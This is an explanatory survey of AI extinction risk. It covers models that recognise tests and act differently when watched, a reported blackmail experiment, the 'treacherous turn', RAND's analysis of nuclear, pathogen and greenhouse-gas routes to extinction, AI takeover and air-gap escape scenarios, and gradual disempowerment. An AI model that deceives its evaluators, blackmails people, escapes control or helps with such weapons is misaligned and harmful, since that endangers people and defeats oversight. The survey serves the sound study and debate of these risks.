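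Testing is especially difficult because models may recognize a test. The newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful in a real setting, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 apparently did. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it stated that the situation was real. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to what it would do outside the test.

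Supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisors is harder still. In 2023 OpenAI researchers tested this indirectly by using a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, to train the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, the trained model performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, surpassing the weaker model that trained it. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 had no reason to deceive the weaker model. A capable system with its own aims might behave well throughout training and pursue those aims once it could do so safely, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a "treacherous turn".

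Researchers can use present models to show that a kind of failure is possible and to test remedies, but not to show how a remedy will work on a system clever enough to understand and evade it. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as proof that the first attempt will fail. It seems fairer to call it a serious gap in knowledge, which would shrink if capability grew gradually and each generation of AI could help check the next.

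### The dispute over Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and brought this argument to a huge audience. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and suggested that stopping a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

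Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the danger was real and put it above 10 percent within a decade. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger and Coxon were both talking about future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

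The warning divided opinion at once. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI researchers backed it and the Pentagon rejected it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, told readers they did not need to worry about extinction by 2030. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. He also defended Coxon against false claims about his career and politics, and thought him well placed to describe what people inside the companies believe.

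LeCun was blunter, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said he had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". In Paris he suggested that such warnings were partly a way for companies to look ethical, and said they showed an enormous superiority complex.

Self-interest does not explain Coxon's case well. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to win would lead to. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore mostly a prediction. His testimony is good evidence that many people who build AI are frightened, but how well founded their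 fear is depends on the five premises.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Business Today describes a similar split among writers at MIT Technology Review. One saw no realistic path to extinction from present AI, while another pointed out that several once speculative developments had become plausible. Someone can agree with Marcus about 2030 and still share Coxon's worry about what comes later. LeCun's disagreement is more fundamental, because he expects people to be able to design the aims of very intelligent machines, while Coxon thinks the companies are about to build such machines without knowing how to design their aims.

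## By what means AI could kill everyone

A superintelligence that escaped human control would still need a physical way to kill more than eight billion people. In May 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American think tank, published a study of whether AI could do this with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or powerful greenhouse gases. They concluded that causing extinction would be extremely hard but that they could not rule it out. Critics replied that an AI could take control first and kill people later, or invent weapons nobody has thought of. Skeptics object that there is no way to test a claim about unknown weapons.

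### RAND's hypothesis

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

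Human extinction is a very demanding standard. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people alive, an attacker would have to kill more than 99.99994 percent of them. A disease that killed 99.99 percent would leave over 800,000 survivors.

### Missiles, germs and gases

The team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. The Los Angeles Times article *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports the team's view that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", though that could change if governments connect AI to the weapons.

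Even if those safeguards failed and an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, RAND's Vermeer expects some people to survive. The warheads are too few to contaminate all farmland, and burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Research on soot and famine also suggests that some people would survive, since about a billion would still have food even in the worst forecast.

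The team took disease more seriously. It judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them after the pandemic had killed the people who kept its power stations running. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction.

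People often overlook the difficulty of reaching everyone. Broad and Metz write in *AI could possibly end humanity* that a gallon of anthrax could end human life "if suitably distributed". Anthrax hardly spreads between people, so a dose would have to be brought to every person on Earth. Mirror bacteria would spread much more on their own if they could live in soil and water.

The third route is to heat the planet deliberately. The team did not think extra carbon dioxide would be enough, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's description of this as "a true extinction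 threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

A rough calculation suggests that Vermeer's amount is too small. Sulfur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment, is the most powerful greenhouse gas that the IPCC has assessed. Releasing 300 million tonnes would add about 11.5 parts per billion to the air, and each part per billion traps about 0.57 watts per square meter:

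11.5 × 0.57 ≈ 6.6 watts per square meter

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square meter and warms the world by about 3 °C, so this much gas would add roughly 5 °C. Abrupt changes such as the loss of low clouds could add more. That would be a catastrophe, but cooler regions would probably remain habitable, and making them uninhabitable would take several times as much gas. Even 300 million tonnes would contain as much fluorine as the world's fluorspar mines supply in about 50 years at the current rate. Scientists traced a much smaller illegal release of CFCs to eastern China, so an operation on this scale would be very hard to hide from them.

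### What an AI would need

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The RAND researchers thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Robots could supply some of the physical control. Another RAND paper warns that millions of them may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But today's robots could not keep the AI running once people were gone.

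The claim that an AI would need all four is probably too strong. A long-lived gas would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped working, and The Sociable's summary of the report does not list survival without people among the requirements for geoengineering. Human accomplices could also make up for what an AI lacked. For example, a cult that wanted everyone dead would supply the aim, and the AI might contribute only technical skill.

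The attacker could also combine methods. In the report's example, nuclear strikes on the surviving population centers follow a disease, which would then not have to be quite so deadly. A small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, according to the report. Extinction is therefore easier than it looks when each weapon is considered alone, but the attacker would still have to find people who have scattered.

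Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather cut nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics. These measures would also help against human attackers. But the case against a halt depends on how the benefits compare with the probability of disaster, which the study did not estimate.

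### Control first, killing later

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the RAND team had set the wrong test. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, but use enough force to make resistance look pointless. Barten's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which he says killed 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. An AI that took control this way could kill the survivors later, by any method and over any length of time.

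This is a serious gap in the RAND study, which examined what an attacker could do to a population still free to hide and fight back. But the Rotterdam figure makes conquest look far too easy. The Dutch surrendered to a German army that had already been fighting in the Netherlands for days before the bombing, and they expected to live under occupation. People who know they are going to die have much less reason to give in, as the Warsaw ghetto uprising showed in 1943. An AI would therefore need some equivalent of an army, and would have to hide any plan to kill everyone.

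Barten suggests that an AI could manipulate people through the media and pay them with stolen money. When a reader asked for a concrete strategy, he answered that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it, as past genocides show. That answer doesn't explain how the AI would gain control. If it gained control everywhere, though, there would be nobody left to rescue people the way the Allied armies rescued the Dutch in 1945.

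### Can known weapons tell us about unknown ones?

Barten also saw no reason an advanced AI would limit itself to the three fields RAND studied. A 1930 list of ways to destroy a city would not have included the atomic bomb, because scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. Even if no known weapon could kill everyone, an AI could still do so with one that is not yet known.

New weapons would face some of the same obstacles as known ones. To kill everyone, any weapon would have to reach remote islands and Antarctic stations, and somebody or something would have to obtain the materials and build it before anyone intervened. The atomic bomb was a new idea, but making it took more than 100,000 workers and enormous factories. Freitas found that even imaginary self-copying nanomachines would be limited by heat and travel time. RAND's findings about missiles and germs are of little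 use in judging an AI that can invent new weapons, but most of RAND's four requirements would still apply.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to overcome such obstacles quickly. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on their book's website, treats living things as a guide to what engineers could build at the molecular scale. It adds that a superintelligence could probably think at least 10,000 times as fast as a human on existing hardware, and that the need to run physical experiments would probably not hinder it much.

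Suppose human scientists would need ten years to develop a new weapon, five for thinking and five for experiments. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in under four and a half hours, but the experiments would still take five years. To finish the project in six months, it would have to cut the time for experiments by 90%, perhaps by choosing them better or running many at once. That may be possible, but nobody can know whether it is for a weapon that hasn't been designed.

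Moon, who co-wrote the RAND report, has since worked on a way to judge the danger without naming a weapon. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from ecological models of populations and ecosystems. The method is still a proposal and does not yet estimate how likely extinction is.

### Does anyone have to name the route?

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, CNN asked several experts how software could kill everyone within a decade. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a superintelligence could trick someone into making and releasing a virus, since researchers already ask AI models which experiments to run. Scripps News carried the story.

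Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thought this would be much harder than it sounds. He compared it to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the whole model. He also pointed out that plans for chemical weapons are on the internet but attacks are rare, because governments police the supply of materials. The second point is stronger because it holds even if AI gets better at writing the missing instructions. AI may do so, and tests have begun to measure how much it helps in biology, but instructions do not help someone whose order for materials is refused.

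Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, said that nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", or not connected to the public internet. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had to get in on a USB drive. An AI might get past an air gap the same way, by persuading or deceiving somebody into carrying the drive. Even so, launching a country's missiles would be far harder than damaging some machinery. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on nuclear risk, said that AI makes nuclear war more dangerous but that the danger still lies in the weapons. If so, having fewer weapons would reduce the risk from both AI and human error.

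Soares thinks all this misses the point. "The worry here is not like what if the AI takes our nukes," he told CNN. He fears an AI that could start from almost nothing and make its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. He does not think people can predict how it would do so.

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler explains the book's distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". Predicting that an ice cube will melt in a glass of water is an easy call, even though nobody can predict how each of its molecules will move. Predicting that a strong chess program will win is an easy call in the same way.

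We can therefore reasonably predict an outcome without knowing the steps. But we are confident about ice and chess because we have seen many ice cubes melt and many chess programs win. We have no such record of superintelligences fighting humanity, and killing every human is much harder than beating one at chess. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Adler quotes, fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory and spread across the internet at some point, but doubts that it could then cause extinction.

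Khlaaf's broader complaint was that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) develop this objection most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have a stake in the dispute. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about AI models that precede superintelligence, and explain each new result only after it appears. A colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, they write, but nobody should believe it without evidence. They also expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, which would give people time to find and correct its faults.

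This objection works better against some parts of the argument than others. Researchers can already test whether training produces unintended aims or whether models resist shutdown, and the results so far are mixed. Nobody can safely test in advance whether a superintelligence would kill everyone or spare them, so the objection is a reason to avoid near-certainty on either side. Yudkowsky did once make a dated prediction, which failed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone can be a serial doom-monger and still be right.

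Xing told CNN that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence are fine in conversation, but that laws need a chain of physical evidence. He and Soares could both be partly right, since the obstacles Xing describes may stop present AI models and most human attackers, while a superintelligence could get around them. Governments would then have good reason to strengthen controls on materials and keep AI away from nuclear launch systems, whatever they think of Soares's forecast. But they could not rely on those measures to make it safe to build a superintelligence whose aims nobody understood.

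### When the AI does not rebel

Several routes to extinction do not require an AI that turns against people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and includes a story about each kind.

| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's story |
|---|---|
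| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels and other machinery replace farms, and people starve |
| States | Automated defenses answer each attack with a larger one until the war is worldwide |
| Institutions | A robotics company in a global conflict with governments releases a deadly disease after making a vaccine for its staff |
| Individuals | Terrorists practice a worldwide attack in simulations until they have worked out the problems |
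| An AI | An AI seizes power with human allies, builds an economy that needs no people, and uses living things as raw material |

If an attacker means to kill only some people but almost everyone dies, the attacker still counts as intending to kill. An event that fits several categories belongs to the first one that applies.

Only the last story depends on an AI that intends to kill. In the stories about states and terrorists, AI could do exactly what its users want, so making it more obedient would not prevent the disaster and might help the attackers. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health also stressed human misuse in October 2026. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission found that 2 of 17 major threats, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, had "extinction potential". It described loss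 of control over AI as a further pathway. An accompanying editorial in *The Lancet* judged the likelihood of both threats to be low.

In their stories, Critch and Tsimerman describe what could happen but do not estimate how likely it is, and some of their dates already look much too early. In the first story, for example, humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027. In some of the stories, most people die, but not everyone. RAND would not count that as extinction, and it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never recover.

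The first story challenges RAND's conclusion that extinction is implausible unless somebody is trying to cause it. RAND reached that conclusion by studying three ways to attack people, and did not consider an economy that gradually stops feeding them. Guarding missiles and laboratories would not prevent this, because people would lose their farmland through ordinary business decisions.

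## Gradual dependence on machines

Humanity could in principle lose control of its future without an attack, by handing over so much work and so many decisions to machines that it could never take them back. The English writer Samuel Butler raised this possibility in 1863. In 2025 a group of researchers described a modern version, which they called "gradual disempowerment". They argued that governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work and consent, and that AI could remove that need. Critics reply that people could keep their property, votes and ability to resist even if they no longer worked.

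### Butler and Kaczynski

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Butler, then a young sheep farmer, had signed "Cellarius". It applied the new theory of evolution to machinery, with human choice in place of natural selection. Butler expected machines to become the superior race and people to become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people might be quite comfortable, because machines would treat them well while needing them for food, repairs and construction.

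Butler proposed destroying every machine. He wrote that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but this last step is a real argument. It is weak because people could not give up farming either, yet crops do not control them. Dependence is dangerous if people also lose the ability to change what they depend on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats delegating decisions as routine, and as an existential concern only if people permanently lose the means to revise the arrangement.

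The passage that alarmed Joy in 1998 describes how that might happen. Its author, Theodore Kaczynski, killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs over 17 years. One of the injured was a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning. The argument can be judged separately from the murders, which it does not excuse.

Kaczynski supposed that machines come to do everything better than people. In the first case, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is so complicated that no human can make the decisions that keep it running. Nobody chooses to surrender and the machines do not rebel, but by then "turning them off would amount to suicide". In the second case, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. It might kill the rest, persuade them to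 have fewer children until they die out, or keep them like domestic animals.

The weakest step in the first case is the inference that complex systems leave people helpless. Most legislators could not run a power station, but they can change the rules for power stations and dismiss the people in charge. Switching off the whole electricity grid would kill many people, but engineers can replace it one plant at a time. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if machines also take over checking and replacing machines. Developers already use AI to monitor AI, so this is possible, but people still choose the monitors and can overrule them.

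### Could robots price people out?

Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who came to a similar conclusion through economics. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life.

Suppose a hectare of farmland grows food worth $2,000 a year, but a company could earn $20,000 by covering it with solar panels to power AI. The company could easily outbid the farmer. If companies did this on most farmland, food would become scarce, and its price would have to rise about tenfold before farming paid as well as computing. People whose wages had also risen tenfold could still afford food, but those who had lost their jobs to robots could not, unless they had some other income.

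Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks did their work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote. Moravec expected some "breathing room", since governments could tax the robot industries and support people comfortably, perhaps for a long while. His argument depends on whether governments would keep doing this.

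### What happens when institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence large institutions in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed, since an economy or a state that fails its people badly enough stops working. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

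In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Competition could break this link even if employers wanted to keep it. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* describes a hypothetical hammer factory owner who likes the staff but whose competitor buys robots. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner has to replace the staff or close.

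Kulveit and colleagues see a similar safeguard in culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed living people to carry them, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear. AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, so ideas that harm people could persist whatever happened to those people.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, but AI could change this. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and the government taxes all income at 30 percent. AI then triples production but reduces workers' share of it to 5 percent.

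| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits and other income | 40 | 285 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax on other income | 12 | 85.5 |
| Wage tax as a share of revenue | 60% | 5% |

In this example, the government could keep workers from becoming poor by giving them 50 of its 90 units of revenue. Their income after tax would rise from 42 to 60.5, and the government would still have more left for other spending than before. But more than four fifths of workers' income would depend on the government's willingness to keep paying. If they all refused to work, the government would lose only a twentieth of its revenue.

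Redistribution keeps people fed, but it also increases the state's economic power over citizens who no longer have economic power over the state. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to get necessities, as Moravec feared. Economic growth could hide relative disempowerment for a long time.

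A permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent because automated police and armies would not refuse orders, and because a country that kept people in charge might fall behind its rivals. They also think people could go extinct if machines outcompeted them for land and energy.

### Sudden and accumulating risks

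In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, a "decisive" risk. In an "accumulative" risk, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. These harms include manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in official announcements, and mass layoffs might leave governments short of money. A cyberattack might then cut off electricity when few people would believe emergency instructions.

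This differs from gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a collapse and could end with the economy booming. It is easier to see how accumulating harms could cause a global catastrophe than why nobody could recover from it. A collapse would shut down much of the AI that helped cause it, and survivors would probably have more to rebuild with than after a nuclear war.

### Can people keep power without work?

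People have always had sources of power besides work. Pensioners have stopped working, but they vote in large numbers, and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. Shareholders live partly on other people's work. If people kept their shares, their votes and the protection of the courts, they might live on the profits of machines in much the same way.

Ownership is the less secure of these protections. The poorer half of the world's people own only about 2 percent of its wealth, so they have little to live on besides wages. Even large owners can lose influence when new kinds of wealth grow faster than theirs. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

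Whether voting can survive is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil states, which often depend little on taxing their citizens and tend to respond less to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Strong institutions can evidently survive a government's sudden wealth. However, even oil-rich governments need soldiers, police and officials, so oil states can't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

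Earlier automation is a better reason for optimism. Power looms, tractors and computers eliminated many jobs, but wages rose in the long run, and American workers' share of national income stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Those machines did particular tasks, so workers could move to others. Moving would no longer help if AI and robots could also do the new tasks.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages first rise and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. While many tasks still need people, machines make workers more productive, so employers compete to hire them. Once only a few such tasks remain, there are too many workers for them, and wages fall. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore be consistent with both the hopeful view and the gloomy one.

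Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as passive, even though workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also points out that the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions and are unlikely to follow the same path. If one country lost control, the loss would not be permanent for humanity as long as others avoided it.

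People's resistance to machines is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth slide into powerlessness, but resistance has limits. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the machines spread. The Hollywood writers won restrictions on AI because the studios still needed their work. People who want to keep control therefore have good reason to secure it in law while employers and governments still depend on their work.

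### How much people already delegate

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that some people let AI make personal decisions for them and often like the result. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common severe problem, and it was possible in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some other conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages and apparently sent them almost unchanged. Some people who sent AI-written messages later regretted it.

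In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, and the kinds of people leaving ratings may have changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such ratings to train models, so they could unintentionally reward dependence. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but their new study is about individuals and does not show that humans are losing control of institutions.

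Delegation may also weaken the skills people need to take a task back. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 percent afterward. Something else may have changed at the clinics, but a drop of this size is worrying because doctors are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Still, losing a skill does not always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that drivers who can't navigate by the stars lose nothing important by using GPS.

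Some new products let users delegate much more to machines. Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, which summarizes an analysis by the journalist Ezra Klein, describes Muse, an assistant from Meta that can access a user's email, calendar and bank accounts. Users can still withdraw that access, so they have not yet suffered the permanent loss that would make delegation an existential risk.

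People might find it hard to notice when they lose control to machines. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, the RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that AI can shape a decision by choosing which options people see. If an AI cuts 500 job applicants to three and a manager picks one, the manager has formally made the decision, but the AI has rejected 497 people and the manager only two. Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people overrule AI, how long they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI handles. These figures would be much better evidence of lost control than the popularity of chatbots.

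### Heidegger and the way people see the world

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger worried less about who controls machines than about how technology changes people's view of the world. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and returned to teaching in 1951 after six years of political banishment, as Thomson notes in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*. As with Kaczynski, his record does not settle whether he was right about technology.

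In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger argues that modern technology leads people to see everything as a stock of resources waiting for use, which he calls "enframing". His example is a hydroelectric plant that turns the Rhine into a supplier of power, whereas an old wooden bridge leaves the river as it is. People can come to see one another this way too, and Heidegger noticed that they already spoke of "human resources". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the example of a forest that people value only for its wood and no longer see as sacred.

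Heidegger thought the main threat from technology was that people had come to see the world only as raw material, not that machines could kill them. "The actual threat has already affected man in his essence," he wrote. But people who saw the world this way could survive indefinitely, so this is a threat to human character and not to survival. Heidegger did not think the change had to be permanent, and hoped that recognizing the danger could help people escape it.

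His claim is also hard to test. Industrial countries have created national parks, which suggests that people still value nature for its own sake. Heidegger anticipated this objection, arguing that even the Rhine's scenery had become a product for the tourist industry. If both a dam and a protected landscape confirm the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it.

Grey and Segerie describe a more specific worry about character, "ikigai risk", named after a Japanese word for a purpose in life. People might be safe and comfortable but feel useless because AI did everything worthwhile better than they could. Chess gives some reason to doubt this, since millions of people still enjoy playing it decades after a computer first beat the world champion. But most of them play for fun, and losing a job that others depended on could be much harder to bear.

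## How large the risk is, and whether it is rising

Nobody can measure the chance that technology will end humanity, but many people have estimated it. Estimates of the chance of extinction from all causes this century run from about 1 to 19 percent, and some people who study AI give higher figures for AI alone. Natural hazards can account for only a small part of this risk, since humans have survived them for at least 200,000 years. Researchers disagree about whether the danger will last. If it is temporary, faster technological progress might make humanity safer by shortening the dangerous period.

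### The natural background rate

If natural hazards often wiped out species like ours, we probably would not be here, so our survival puts a limit on the natural risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated that limit. If the chance of extinction is p in every year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is:

(1 − p)^200,000

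Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk of human extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They base this on how long our species has survived, which is about 200,000 years. A species facing a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have about a 1 in 10 chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would be about 1 in 1.6 million. Over a century, the two limits are about 1 in 870 and 1 in 140, though the true risk could be much smaller. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the first limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

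One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long history behind them, however dangerous their planet is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with several models. If natural hazards usually destroyed a species within 1,000 years, and science appeared by a chance step that took a million years on average, a few species would still develop science. Nearly all of them would do so early, typically within about 1,000 years, because the slow ones would already have died out. Our species is much older than that. In this model, correcting for survivorship never raises the limit of 1 in 87,000 above about 1 in 53,000.

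The answer fails if science cannot appear until almost 200,000 years have passed. The researchers find such a fixed schedule implausible because the timing varied between regions. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but these became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Fossils of other animals provide a check that does not depend on human survival. The highest extinction rate the researchers cite for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species, well within their limits.

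Our ancestors' survival gives no such assurance about dangers they never faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and by the same one-in-ten standard, surviving that long rules out only a yearly extinction risk from them above about 1 in 36. The record for advanced AI is shorter, so it rules out even less.

A technological risk can also be small and still exceed the natural one. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. The one in 1,000 is an assumption, and most people who have studied nuclear winter expect survivors.

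### The main estimates

Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*. Toby Ord's 2020 book put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse or tyranny, at one in six within a century. Ord gave AI the largest share of that risk, followed by engineered pandemics. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as wanting readers to take only the "right order of magnitude" from his numbers.

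Ord has since changed his view of individual risks. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. He also judged that the pandemic had exposed weak institutions but sped up work on vaccines. But his estimate of the total risk has stayed at roughly one in six, according to a later interview in The Generalist, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*.

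The most careful attempt to compare different groups' estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 80 experts on the various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, with prizes for persuading others. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

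In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) polled 272 AI experts in late 2025 over three rounds, so that they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. This poll used a much lower threshold than extinction, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

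Some well-known figures come from individuals or small groups. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. A year later, his colleague Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used 75 percent in a worked example about the final stage of AI development.

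| Date | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford conference participants | Extinction by 2100, any cause | 19% (median) |
| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | All causes 1 in 6; AI 1 in 10; engineered pandemics 1 in 30; nuclear war 1 in 1,000; climate change 1 in 1,000; natural hazards 1 in 10,000 |
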